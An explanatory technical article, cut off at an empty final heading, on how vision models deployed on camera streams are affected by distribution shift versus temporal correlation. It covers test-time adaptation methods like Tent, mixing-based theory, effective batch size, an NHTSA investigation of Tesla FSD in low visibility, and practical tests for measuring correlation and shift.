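# Vision models on changing, correlated data streams: separating distribution shift from temporal correlation

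## What a deployed camera model receives, and what it was trained to expect

A vision model is a neural network that makes a prediction about an image, such as the class of the object in it. Engineers train the model on a large collection of labelled images, measure its error on other images from the same collection, and then install it in a car, a security system or a robot. From then on it receives a stream, which is a sequence of unlabelled images in the order they arrive.

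The stream usually differs from the training images in two ways. Light, weather, place and camera change over time (distribution shift), and images that arrive close together resemble each other (temporal correlation). *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats shift as global and correlation as local. A change in the weather alters every image over a period, whereas an object in one video frame will probably appear in the next few frames and then leave.

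### One drive, from dry daylight into night

A car, for example, might have a forward-facing camera that records 30 frames a second. A classifier trained on daylight photographs labels the main road user in each frame as a car, lorry, cyclist or pedestrian. The car sets out on a dry afternoon, meets rain after half an hour and arrives after dark. The 90-minute drive produces 162,000 frames.

Dusk is a slow shift, in which the images darken over perhaps forty minutes and no single frame marks the change. A tunnel causes an abrupt shift, in which yellow lamps replace daylight within a second, and the change reverses a minute later. Label correlation is a burst of one class. For example, after a town centre full of pedestrians, the camera may reach a motorway where nearly every frame shows a car for twenty minutes. Frame repetition occurs when consecutive images show almost the same scene. At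 108 km/h the camera advances one metre between frames, so thirty consecutive images may all show the back of the same car, and together they provide hardly more information about the model's error than one of them would.

Even a stationary camera can produce a stream with both distribution shift and temporal correlation. *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (Yuan, Xie and Li, 2023) describes a surveillance camera that captures many people after work and few during working hours, while the light changes from day to night.

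### The i.i.d. assumption

Most supervised learning assumes that images are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.): each one comes separately from one fixed distribution, in training and in use alike. Write $p(x,y)$ for the joint distribution of images $x$ and correct answers $y$. Under the assumption, the probability of a set of $n$ labelled images is a plain product,

$$p(x_1,y_1)\,p(x_2,y_2)\cdots p(x_n,y_n),$$

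with the same $p$ in every factor. Shift violates "the same $p$". Correlation violates the product, because the second frame is far from a fresh draw once the first is known.

These violations cause different problems. Suppose a frozen model, one whose weights and stored settings no longer change, processes each frame separately. Its average error is the sum of the per-frame errors divided by $n$, so shuffling all 162,000 frames of the drive would not change it. Replacing the daylight frames with night frames could raise it a great deal. Correlation harms whatever engineers compute across frames, such as a running average of brightness, an update to the weights, an alarm that fires after several odd images, or the error bar on an accuracy figure. It can also help, because a system with thirty views of one car can outvote a single misreading.

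### Three things that can shift

A survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, sorts shifts by which part of $p(x,y)$ changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images $p(x)$ changes, but the correct answer for any given image stays the same, so $p(y|x)$ is unchanged. When a model trained in clear weather is used in fog or snow, for example, the classes are the same but look different. Rain, dusk and the tunnel are also examples of covariate shift.

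Label shift changes the class frequencies $p(y)$ while each class still looks the same. The survey's example is a medical model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased cases, then used in a region where the disease is common. The car would experience label shift if it switched permanently from city deliveries to motorway haulage.

Concept shift changes the correct answer for the same image. Suppose a city opens its bus lanes to all traffic outside rush hour. The correct label for a photograph of an empty bus lane is then "free to enter" at noon and "closed" at five, though the pixels can be identical. If $p(x)$ stays fixed, unlabelled images contain no information about this change, so no method that uses only those images can detect or correct it. Maharana and colleagues restrict their survey to covariate shift, as most of the field does in practice.

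These categories can overlap. The survey's fourth category is conditional shift, in which class frequencies stay the same but the appearance of each class changes, as when "car" meant mostly sedans in training and means trucks in use. Rain that changes the images but not the mix of traffic fits the definitions of both conditional shift and covariate shift.

Label shift is also easy to confuse with label correlation. During twenty minutes of motorway driving, the class frequencies differ from those in town. Whether this difference is label shift depends on the period used to define the underlying distribution. If the car alternates between town and motorway in the same proportions every day, the long-run frequencies stay the same, and the twenty-minute difference is due to correlation. This period must be chosen before either effect can be formally measured.

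### A case on file: cameras in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating failures under changed visibility in Full Self-Driving, Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance software. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system meant to recognize deteriorating camera images and warn the driver.

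NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD software in October 2024 and closed it on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), the closing summary, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne obscurants, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed further crashes in which the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes.

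On the day it closed the evaluation, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis under the same title. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002, and includes six more recent incidents that may be related. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, KSL reported in *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognizing it, and the driver being alerted. Some answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to complete its response to eight of the questions, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The investigation was therefore still open in August 2026, with no recall.

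Calculating a failure rate from the nine crashes would require knowing how many drives through glare or fog ended safely. The count may also be too low, because Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that NHTSA thought could have led to under-reporting. The case does not cover everything on the example drive, because the July letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and a footnote says wipers and headlights may deal with ordinary rain and darkness. Glare can make an image unfamiliar, but where sunlight saturates the sensor, the vehicle ahead may also be missing from the image, and no change to the model would recover it. The case does document a deployed camera system whose inputs deteriorated without a timely alarm.

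### What a normalization layer computes

Where the information is still in the image, much of the trouble arises inside the network, and the batch-normalization layer is a good place to see it. Many image networks contain dozens of these layers. The layer before each one produces, for every image, a set of grids called channels. Each channel holds numbers for how strongly some pattern, an edge for instance, occurs at each position. For a batch of $B$ images and a channel $c$ of height $H$ and width $W$, the layer takes the mean and variance of all the values $F$ in that channel:

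$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{BHW}\sum_{b,h,w} F_{b,c,h,w}, \qquad \sigma_c^2 = \frac{1}{BHW}\sum_{b,h,w}\left(F_{b,c,h,w}-\mu_c\right)^2.$$

It then re-centres and re-scales each value $F$ in two steps:

$$z = \frac{F-\mu_c}{\sqrt{\epsilon+\sigma_c^2}}, \qquad \text{output} = \beta_c + \gamma_c\,z.$$

The network learns the scale $\gamma_c$ and the offset $\beta_c$ in training, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training the layer uses the statistics of the current batch and also keeps a running average of them. After deployment it normally uses the stored averages, so each frame's result depends on that frame alone.

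Suppose an edge channel has mean 10 and standard deviation 2 in the daylight training images, and rain reduces these to 6 and 1. For an edge that scores 7 in the rain, normalizing with the stored training statistics gives $(7-10)/2 = -1.5$, the value of an unusually weak edge. That value then affects every later layer. Normalizing with statistics from the current rainy batch instead gives $(7-6)/1 = +1$, the same value that an equally prominent edge, with a score of 12, would have produced in daylight.

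One remedy is to normalize with batch statistics, the mean and variance of the frames that have just arrived. This needs no labels or training, but it does need a varied batch. Sixty-four consecutive frames cover about two seconds of the drive, and if all of them show the same car, the mean reflects that car as much as the rain. Subtracting the mean then removes part of what the model needs to recognize the car. Yuan and colleagues found that this remedy's performance falls rapidly as correlation rises.

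### Adapting without labels

Engineers can also try to handle shift before deployment. Domain generalization trains a model on data from several sets of conditions in the hope that it will work in new ones. Domain adaptation trains a model on labelled images from the old conditions and unlabelled images from the new. Both produce a frozen model, and Maharana and colleagues point out that such a model cannot recover when the stream changes in ways its makers did not anticipate.

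Test-time adaptation starts from the trained model, called the source model, and updates it during deployment using only the unlabelled images that arrive. In the continual version that the survey describes, the method has no access to the original training data, receives no signal when conditions change, and processes each batch only once. Without labels, it cannot compute the model's error, so it needs a substitute that depends only on the model's predictions.

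Entropy is one such substitute. If the model assigns probability $p_k$ to class $k$, the entropy of its prediction is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k,$$

which is low when one class takes nearly all the probability and high when the classes share it. With three classes and natural logarithms, the prediction (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has entropy 0.11, and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10. Entropy minimization adjusts the model so that this number falls. Pseudo-labels are a blunter tool for the same purpose: the method takes the model's most probable class, treats it as though a person had supplied it, and trains on it in the ordinary way. Either way, the class that already leads gains probability, whether or not it is correct.

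The simplest full method is Tent, short for "test entropy", from *Tent* (2020). For each batch, it normalizes with the batch statistics, makes its predictions and averages their entropy. It then takes a gradient step that updates only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in the normalization layers, and the new values apply from the next batch on. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) calls Tent pioneering and lists many successors. The formula above shows why such a small change can work. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) explains that normalization matches the internal features to the current input, and that a scale and an offset per channel are enough to correct many changes in mean and variance.

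*Tent*, the original paper, held that entropy minimization did not need limited updates. Earlier methods had needed them because too much progress on a substitute task can interfere with the real one. Later work does not support *Tent*'s claim for long or correlated streams. A model that answers "car" with full certainty to every image has zero entropy, and on the motorway it would be right most of the time. This outcome is called collapse, and Yuan and colleagues name correlated images as a cause. They also argue that both entropy minimization and pseudo-labels become less reliable under continual change, because faulty updates accumulate. Maharana and colleagues add catastrophic forgetting, in which many updates on unlabelled data erode the source model's original abilities. Zhou and colleagues assume in their theory that a step that lowers the substitute loss also points towards lower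 true loss, up to a bounded error, but only for weights near those of the source model.

### Four kinds of stream

Researchers commonly test these methods on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made these datasets by adding noise, blur, fog and other artificial corruptions, at five levels of severity, to the test images of standard datasets with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. The labels stay valid, so the datasets provide covariate shift, but they consist of separate still images, and the experimenter has to decide the order in which the model receives them.

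Experiments differ in how they order the images. Yuan and colleagues classified the field's test settings by whether the distribution stays stable or changes during the stream, and whether each image arrives independently or is correlated with its neighbours. The table uses the field's names for these settings, and its examples are variations on the drive.

| | Independent sampling | Correlated sampling |
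|---|---|---|
| **Stable distribution** | Fully test-time adaptation: photographs from many cars in steady rain, in random order | Non-i.i.d. test-time adaptation: video from one car in steady rain, on a route that alternates between town and motorway |
| **Changing distribution** | Continual test-time adaptation: single photographs from randomly chosen cars, as afternoon turns to night | Practical test-time adaptation: the whole drive, frame by frame |

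"Stable" means that conditions stay the same throughout the stream. The rain in the top row can still be far from the daylight in the training images, and must be for the model to have anything to adapt to.

*GoTTA be Diverse* (2026), a paper on which past images an adapting model should store, still uses the same four settings. It presents them in order of increasing difficulty and calls the combined one the most realistic. The combined setting is plainly the most realistic for a car camera, but the ordering is more doubtful. The continual and non-i.i.d. settings each contain a difficulty that the other lacks, so a method can cope with one and fail in the other. If a method does poorly on the whole drive, the cause is therefore unclear until someone runs the same method in the neighbouring cells of the table. The experiments also cover less of the correlated column than the table's examples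 do. Both papers create correlation by skewing the mix of classes in each batch, which imitates the motorway but not thirty frames of the same car.

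## Describing a stream with two separate quantities

A poor result on the whole drive could come from dusk, from the twenty minutes of motorway, or from both. Separating the causes requires one number for how much conditions change and another for how strongly neighbouring frames depend on each other. Zhou and colleagues define both quantities for a model in which images arrive in batches, and the batch at step $t$ comes from a distribution $P_t$ over images and correct answers. Shift is the change in $P_t$ from one step to the next. Correlation is the dependence between images at different steps that remains once the distributions $P_1, P_2, \dots$ are given.

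### Shift as distance travelled

Measuring movement requires a distance between distributions, and Zhou and colleagues use the Wasserstein-1 distance, $W_1$. If each distribution is pictured as a heap of earth spread over the space of possible images, with more earth where images are more probable, $W_1$ is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other. Work here is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. For example, if 30% of the images become 10 units darker and the rest stay the same, the $W_1$ distance in brightness is $0.3 \times 10 = 3$.

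The total shift over $T$ steps is the sum of the distances between neighbouring steps:

$$V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} W_1(P_t, P_{t+1}).$$

Suppose only brightness changes on the drive, it changes by the same amount for every image, and one step lasts a minute. $W_1$ is then the change in average brightness. Entering a tunnel lowers the average from 90 to 30 in one step, and leaving the tunnel restores it in another. Later, dusk lowers it from 90 to 10 at 2 units a minute. $V_T$ is 60 + 60 + 80 = 200, although average brightness ends only 80 units below where it began.

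Label shift and concept shift also add to $V_T$, because $P_t$ covers the correct answers as well as the images. $V_T$ does not include the gap between the training data and the start of the stream, so a model trained in sunshine may do badly throughout a drive in steady rain, even though $V_T = 0$. Zhou and colleagues allow for this gap by treating the start of the stream as one more shift from which the model must recover.

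A large $V_T$ does not necessarily mean large harm either. Zhou and colleagues assume that the loss, the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer, changes by at most a constant times the distance an image moves. The distance between two distributions therefore limits how much a frozen model's average loss can change between them, but the actual change can be as small as zero. For example, a model that ignores brightness could have the same average loss at dusk as in daylight.

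### Cutting the path into stable segments

A distribution that changes slightly at every step is awkward to analyse, so Zhou and colleagues approximate its path with a piecewise-constant one. Their algorithm takes the first distribution as an anchor and measures the distance from it to each later one. It treats the stream as unchanged until the distance exceeds $\Delta_W/2$, where $\Delta_W$ is a resolution the analyst chooses, then declares a shift and makes the current distribution the new anchor. The approximation is therefore never more than $\Delta_W/2$ from the true path.

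With $\Delta_W = 20$, the algorithm declares a shift on entering the tunnel, another on leaving it, and six more during dusk, one for every 12 units of darkening. The general limit on the number of shifts is

$$\left\lceil \frac{2V_T}{\Delta_W} \right\rceil,$$

which is 20 here, against the actual 8. The proof is short. Each declared shift requires more than $\Delta_W/2$ of travel since the last anchor, and these stretches of travel do not overlap, so together they cannot exceed $V_T$.

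This scheme has difficulty with abrupt changes. Zhou and colleagues require every step to be at most $\Delta_W/2$, so with the tunnel's 60-unit drop, $\Delta_W$ must be at least 120. At 120, the algorithm does not detect the tunnel, because a distance of 60 does not exceed the threshold of 60. It cuts the drive only once, late in the dusk.

The proof uses the single-step condition only to ensure that no declared shift exceeds $\Delta_W$. The accuracy of the staircase and the limit on the count hold without it, so someone who only wants to describe a stream can use the finer resolution. The bounds on recovery time, which matter for deciding how to respond to a shift, do need the condition. Shorter steps also help; for example, if the light changes over a second, a frame-by-frame description splits the drop into thirty steps of 2 units.

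All of this assumes the distributions $P_t$ are known. In practice, an engineer has only images drawn from them and has to estimate the distances.

### Correlation as dependence that fades

For correlation, Zhou and colleagues use a coefficient from probability theory called $\phi$-mixing. Take any event $A$ in the stream up to step $t$ and any event $Q$ at least $i$ steps later. The coefficient is the largest amount by which knowing $A$ can change the probability of $Q$:

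$$\phi(i) = \sup_{t,\,A,\,Q} \left| \Pr(Q \mid A) - \Pr(Q) \right|.$$

Suppose the probability that a frame shows a pedestrian is 0.1, but rises to 0.8 if the frame one second earlier shows one. Then $\phi$ at a lag of one second is at least 0.7. It may be higher, because another pair of events may be more strongly linked. The model assumes that dependence fades geometrically, so that $\phi(i) \le r^i$ for some $r$ between 0 and 1. At $r = 0$ the images are independent, and the closer $r$ is to 1, the longer the dependence lasts.

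Distribution shift and temporal correlation can each occur without the other. *Generalization bounds for non-stationary mixing processes* (Kuznetsov and Mohri, 2016) gives an example of each case. In the first, the draws are independent and come from a normal distribution whose mean rises by 1 at each step. Past draws don't affect the probabilities of later ones, so $\phi$ is zero at every lag, while $V_T$ grows by 1 per step. In the second, a single coin flip at the start decides which of two labelled points the sequence repeats forever. Before the flip, each point has probability one half at every step, so the distribution never changes and $V_T = 0$. But the first observation determines all later ones, so $\phi$ is one half at every lag.

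### What 64 correlated frames are worth

Correlation matters to an adapting model because each update averages something over a batch. In gradient methods such as Tent, that something is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights alters the loss fastest. Each frame gives a noisy version of it. Let $x_t$ be the error in frame $t$'s version, with variance at most $\sigma^2$, and treat it as a single number for simplicity. The variance of the average over $B$ frames is

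$$\frac{1}{B^2}\left(\sum_{t}\operatorname{Var}(x_t) + 2\sum_{s<t}\operatorname{Cov}(x_s,x_t)\right).$$

With independent frames the covariances are zero, and the variance is at most $\sigma^2/B$. With correlated frames, Zhou and colleagues limit each covariance by $2\sigma^2\sqrt{\phi(t-s)}$. They take this inequality from a 1986 survey of mixing conditions, which Bradley, in *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions*, later updated. Since $\phi(i) \le r^i$, a pair of frames $i$ apart contributes at most $2\sigma^2 r^{i/2}$, and a batch has fewer than $B$ such pairs. Adding up the geometric series over all lags gives

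$$\text{variance} \le \frac{\sigma^2}{B}\,C, \qquad C = 1 + \frac{4\sqrt{r}}{1-\sqrt{r}}.$$

Zhou and colleagues call $B/C$ the effective batch size because a batch of $B/C$ independent frames would have the same limit on its variance. The table gives the effective batch size for 64 frames and how much dependence could remain after one second for a camera recording 30 frames a second.

| $r$ per frame | $C$ | Effective size of a batch of 64 | Limit on $\phi$ after one second |
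|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 12.8 | practically 0 |
| 0.81 | 37 | 1.7 | 0.002 |
| 0.95 | 155 | 0.4 | 0.21 |

Even $r = 0.81$ means mild temporal correlation for video. At that value, the present frame can change the probability of any event a second later by at most 0.2 percentage points, and footage from a car that follows the same lorry for a minute easily exceeds that limit. The formula stops being informative in the last row, where it gives an effective size of 0.4. That is impossible, because 64 copies of one frame still contain one frame's worth of information. $C$ comes from an upper bound on the variance, and once it exceeds $B$, the formula gives an effective size below one, which is too low to be useful.

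For some processes the exact factor is available. In a first-order autoregressive series, each value is $a$ times the previous one plus fresh noise, so the correlation at lag $i$ is $a^i$. Putting these correlations into the variance formula gives, for a long series,

$$1 + 2\sum_{i\ge1} a^i = \frac{1+a}{1-a},$$

which is 19 at $a = 0.9$. For a batch of only 64 the factor is slightly lower, about 16, because frames near the ends have fewer neighbours. The batch is then worth about 4 independent frames. The bound with $r = 0.81$ has terms that fade at the same rate, since $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$, but its covariance inequality has an extra factor of 2, which turns 19 into 37. This comparison matches only the rates of fading. Some first-order autoregressive processes are not mixing at all, as Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, point out, so no general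 rule converts $a$ into $r$.

The same calculation applies to any average, including a measured accuracy, and gives the effective sample size. *Learning theory estimates with observations from general stationary stochastic processes* (2016) cites a 1946 paper by Bayley and Hammersley on the "effective" number of independent observations in a correlated series. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the drive's 162,000 frames, and that its successes and failures have correlation $0.9^i$ at lag $i$. The effective sample size is then about 8,500, and the standard error of the accuracy is 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.07 if the frames were independent.

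The effective batch size accounts for only part of the harm from correlation, however, because it treats correlation purely as extra noise. During twenty minutes of motorway driving, more than 560 batches in a row consist almost entirely of cars. Their gradients are noisy and also biased in the same direction, so averaging over these batches does not remove the bias. The recovery theory excludes this bias for its baseline method by assuming that each batch's gradient is correct on average, given everything that came before.

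The assumption fails in Zhou and colleagues' own experiments. They ran Tent on ImageNet-C and measured how well its entropy gradient aligned with the gradient of the true loss, with positive values meaning agreement. With images in random order, the alignment was +0.171 and Tent raised accuracy by 14.66 percentage points. With the strongest class bursts, the alignment was −0.028 and Tent lowered accuracy by 12.65 points. A smaller effective batch would explain slower or noisier progress, but not an entropy gradient that points, on average, against the gradient of the true loss.

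### Reordering the frames and changing the light

The best argument for keeping two quantities is that reordering the frames and darkening them have different effects. Reordering leaves the average error of a frozen, frame-by-frame model unchanged, as the shuffled drive showed, but changes whatever the system computes from several frames. Darkening every frame while keeping the order can increase even the frozen model's error, but it cannot strengthen the dependence between frames, because any event that can be defined on the darkened images can also be defined on the originals.

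*NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022), which presents an adaptation method for correlated streams, reports the reordering experiment on CIFAR-10-C, with each image corrupted at the highest severity. The frozen model's error was 42.3% whether the classes came in random order or in bursts. Normalizing with batch statistics reduced the error to 21.6% in random order but raised it to 73.4% with bursts. The images, corruptions and starting weights were the same in both cases, so the difference of almost 52 percentage points comes from order alone. On ImageNet-C, the frozen model's error was 86.1% in both orders, while normalizing with batch statistics gave 76.0% in random order and 96.9% with the images sorted by class.

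The argument applies to the frozen model's average error but not to how its mistakes cluster. An error rate of 5% on the drive is 8,100 wrong frames. Errors scattered singly would hardly affect a system that takes a vote over each second, but if they all came in one block, the car would misread the road for four and a half minutes.

Shuffling all the frames of the drive removes distribution shift as well as correlation. Every position in the new stream has the same chance of holding a night image, so the underlying distribution is the same mixture of afternoon and night throughout, and $V_T$ falls to zero. To change correlation alone, an engineer has to shuffle within stretches short enough for the conditions to be nearly constant.

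### One tunnel, two descriptions

Deciding which stretches count as constant requires choosing a period, the same problem that arose with label shift and label correlation. The tunnel shows how much this choice can matter. On the scale of the drive, $P_t$ moves from daylight to lamplight and back, which adds 120 units to $V_T$. Correlation then covers only shorter-lived things, such as the lorry ahead.

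Over a year, tunnels are a regular part of the roads. Suppose the car spends 5% of its time in them, stays for a minute on average, and has the same chance of leaving at every moment. An engineer can then take $P_t$ to be the same mixture at every step, 95% open road and 5% tunnel. The distribution never shifts, so $V_T$ is zero, and the minute in a tunnel is treated as temporal correlation. A frame one second ahead shows a tunnel with probability 5% when nothing else is known, but about 98% if the car is in a tunnel now, so $\phi$ at that lag is at least 0.93. The tunnel now reduces the effective sample size instead of adding to $V_T$. For estimating the share of time that the car spends in tunnels, the exact factor is about 3,400, so the drive's 162,000 frames are equivalent to about 47 independent ones.

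Both descriptions fit the same recording. One tunnel in a recording is not enough to tell whether tunnels recur at a steady rate, which the second description depends on. The coin flip is the extreme case. Anyone who watches a single run sees the same point repeated forever, and however long they watch, they can't tell that a different start would have given the other point. Finding that out takes recordings of other runs, which in practice means other cars, routes and days.

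Published papers differ on what they treat as shift and what they treat as correlation. Gong and colleagues call their streams temporally correlated, but they write each image and its label as a draw from a distribution $P(x,y \mid t)$ that changes over time. Taken literally, this makes the motorway's cars an example of shift. If the draws are independent once $t$ is given, then $C = 1$ and a batch of 64 counts as 64 independent samples, while $V_T$ grows each time one class replaces another. Zhou and colleagues cite the same method as an example of temporal correlation, which in their model would appear in $r$. The two descriptions differ in whether the timetable of bursts is treated as fixed or random. If it is fixed, the distribution changes over time and the draws can be independent, whereas if it is random, averaging over all possible timetables gives a constant distribution and dependent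 draws.

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios*, take Gong and colleagues' approach further by treating label correlation as the extreme case of changing label frequencies, in which one class has all the probability for a while. They also observe that class frequencies change more often than appearance does, for instance when a car stops at a traffic light under an unchanged sky. This distinction is about speed, so it too depends on a timescale. Their notation describes bursts of a class well enough but describes frame repetition poorly. Thirty independent draws from "cars on this motorway" would show thirty different cars, so to produce thirty views of one car, the distribution would have to narrow to photographs of that car.

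One practical way to choose the timescale is to look at how long the system takes to respond. A system that averages its normalization statistics over five seconds can follow the tunnel as a shift. If it averages over ten minutes, the tunnel is a burst of unrepresentative frames that will distort the average for some time after the car has left. Any report of $V_T$ or an effective sample size should include this timescale, since the numbers mean little without it.

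### What earlier theory had already separated

Learning theorists separated distribution shift from temporal correlation well before anyone did so for test-time adaptation, though they studied learners that find out how wrong their predictions were. *Statistical Learning under Nonstationary Mixing Processes* (Hanneke and Yang, 2015) describes two older lines of work. One allowed dependence but kept the distribution fixed, as *Stability Bounds for Stationary φ-mixing and β-mixing Processes* (2008) does, while the other let the distribution drift but assumed independent data.

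In 2014, Kuznetsov and Mohri gave the first guarantees for both together. They cut a sequence of $T$ observations into $2m$ blocks of length $a$ and use every other block, so that the gaps make the remaining blocks nearly independent. Their bound on future error is the sum of the average loss so far and terms for the richness of the model class, the shift, and sampling error, the last of which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$. Dependence affects the bound mainly through $m$. With ten-second blocks, the drive's 162,000 frames give $m = 270$. A longer recording increases $m$ but does not reduce the shift term, which can grow as old data become less relevant.

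Their measure of shift is the discrepancy, the largest change in expected loss between two times for any model in the class. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it would be zero for a change in lighting that affected no model's loss, however much the images changed. The discrepancy is therefore closer to what an engineer cares about, but its value depends on the model class.

Hanneke and Yang's method has a separate setting for each effect. To choose a model at step $t$, it looks back over a window of $m$ steps and uses only every $k$-th observation. Writing $\beta_k$ for a coefficient that measures dependence at lag $k$ and is never larger than $\phi(k)$, their limit on the excess error has the form

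$$2\times(\text{drift within the window}) + c\sqrt{\frac{d\,k}{m}} + \frac{m}{k}\,\beta_k,$$

where $d$ measures the richness of the class of models and $c$ is a constant. A shorter window contains less drift, and wider spacing lowers $\beta_k$, but each leaves fewer observations and so raises the middle term. A window of 6,000 frames with a spacing of 300, for instance, leaves 20 observations from 200 seconds of video. If the data are independent and the drift per step is at most $\gamma$, no spacing is necessary, and a window of about $d^{1/3}\gamma^{-2/3}$ steps keeps the average excess error to the order of $(d\gamma)^{1/3}$.

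The main theorem guarantees that the average excess error tends to zero when total drift grows more slowly than time. It gives no such guarantee for a camera that records through day and night, however long the stream, because each day adds about the same amount to the total drift.

In their 2018 paper, Kuznetsov and Mohri no longer measure dependence and shift separately. They object that mixing conditions are hard to verify and do not reflect the loss or the class of models. Their new discrepancy compares the expected loss at the next step, given the whole past, with a weighted average of the expected losses at earlier steps, each given its own past. It combines the effects of dependence and shift, and the learner can choose the weights to make it small. In their example, a system moves at random between states, with odds that depend on the current state. Equal weights generally leave a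 discrepancy, but it disappears if only the earlier moments when the system was in its present state are given weight. By analogy, a car entering a tunnel would learn from earlier tunnels. This suits a forecaster who has labels for past data. The operator of an unlabelled camera stream has none, and a single combined number would not show whether to shorten the window or space the frames further apart.

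## Measuring shift and correlation in a real stream

An engineer first measures correlation within a stretch of stable conditions, then compares periods to look for shift. The order matters because deciding whether two periods differ requires an error bar for the difference, and that error bar depends on how many independent frames each period is equivalent to.

Information from outside the images makes it possible to choose a stable stretch without already knowing where the shifts are. On the example drive, the clock, the map, and the wiper and headlight switches are enough to find ten minutes (18,000 frames) of dry afternoon motorway without a tunnel.

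### Correlation by lag

The engineer reduces each frame to a few numbers, such as its average brightness, the entropy of the frozen model's prediction, and some of the features that the network computes just before its decision. For one such number $f_t$, with average $\bar f$ over $n$ frames, the autocorrelation at lag $k$ is

$$\hat\rho_k = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n-k}(f_t-\bar f)(f_{t+k}-\bar f)}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}(f_t-\bar f)^2}.$$

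It is near 1 when frames $k$ apart have almost the same value and near 0 when they are unrelated. The estimated effective sample size for the average of $f$ is

$$\hat n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat\rho_k}.$$

The sum has to stop at some lag $K$, usually where the autocorrelation first drops to about zero. Summing the autocorrelations at every lag up to $n-1$ gives exactly $-1/2$ for any data, because deviations from the average sum to zero, and this would make the denominator zero. If the autocorrelation is 0.9 at lag one and shrinks by the same factor at each further lag, the 18,000 frames are equivalent to about 950 independent frames. The autocorrelation of another feature of the same frames may shrink far more slowly, so each feature needs its own estimate.

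Statisticians often start with the Ljung–Box test, which adds up the squared autocorrelations and checks whether the total is too large for independent data. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) presents a generator of artificial streams and uses the test to confirm that the generated data are autocorrelated. Video is almost certainly autocorrelated, and the test does not measure how much harm the correlation does.

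Slow shift inside the stretch is the main hazard. Suppose brightness varies from scene to scene with a standard deviation of 10 units, and the engineer mistakenly includes the forty minutes of dusk, when brightness also falls by 80 units. The measured autocorrelation at a lag of one minute is then nearly 0.8, even if scenes a minute apart are otherwise unrelated. One check is to double the length of the stretch, which should roughly double the effective sample size. If the effective sample size stalls or falls instead, conditions were probably changing.

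*Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) goes further and argues that any stream with drift also has temporal dependence. As with class bursts, this can hold if the timing of the drift is treated as random, but not if it is fixed in advance. The measured autocorrelation looks the same in both cases, so the engineer needs the clock and the map to tell them apart.

### Runs of the same predicted class

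Label correlation lengthens runs of identical labels. If neighbouring labels agree with probability $q$, the average run is about $1/(1-q)$ records long. The Electricity dataset, widely used in research on data streams, has 45,312 half-hourly records labelled by whether the electricity price in New South Wales rose or fell. Falls make up 58% of the labels. If the labels were independent, neighbours would agree 51% of the time and runs would average about two records. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, found 85% agreement, which means an average run of nearly seven.

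A camera stream has no labels, so the engineer measures runs from the frozen model's predictions. The model's mistakes break up these runs. Isolated errors on 5% of frames would split the twenty minutes of cars into runs of about 20 frames. Ignoring interruptions shorter than, say, half a second fixes most of this. Predictions from an adapting model are unsuitable because the model also produces very long runs if it collapses.

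How features change within a run of identical predictions can separate label correlation from frame repetition. If the model predicts "car" for minutes while the car's features change every few seconds, different cars are passing. If the features barely change, the camera is following one car.

The drive contains one twenty-minute stretch of motorway, so it gives only one observation of how long such stretches last. Estimating the effect of bursts this long takes many drives.

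### Comparing two periods

The simplest test for shift subtracts a feature's average in one window from its average in another and divides by the standard error of the difference. If the frames are independent and there is no shift, the absolute value of the result exceeds about 2 only 5% of the time. The test misses changes that don't affect the average, such as a loss of contrast that darkens the bright parts and lightens the dark ones.

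The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores how alike two images are, typically from 1 for identical features down towards 0 for very different ones. With $\bar k(A,B)$ for the average score over all pairs of one frame from window $A$ and one from window $B$,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar k(A,A) + \bar k(B,B) - 2\,\bar k(A,B).$$

The MMD is large when frames resemble others in their own window more than those in the other window. To test for a shift, the engineer usually pools the frames, shuffles them into two new windows several hundred times and recomputes the MMD each time. If the original MMD is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, it counts as a shift at the 5% level.

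A third option is to train a classifier on half the frames to tell which window an image came from, and test it on the other half. Accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no difference between the windows. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) gives the reasoning. A distribution changes over time exactly when an observation and its arrival time are statistically dependent, so testing whether they are independent tests for shift.

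### How correlated frames cause false alarms

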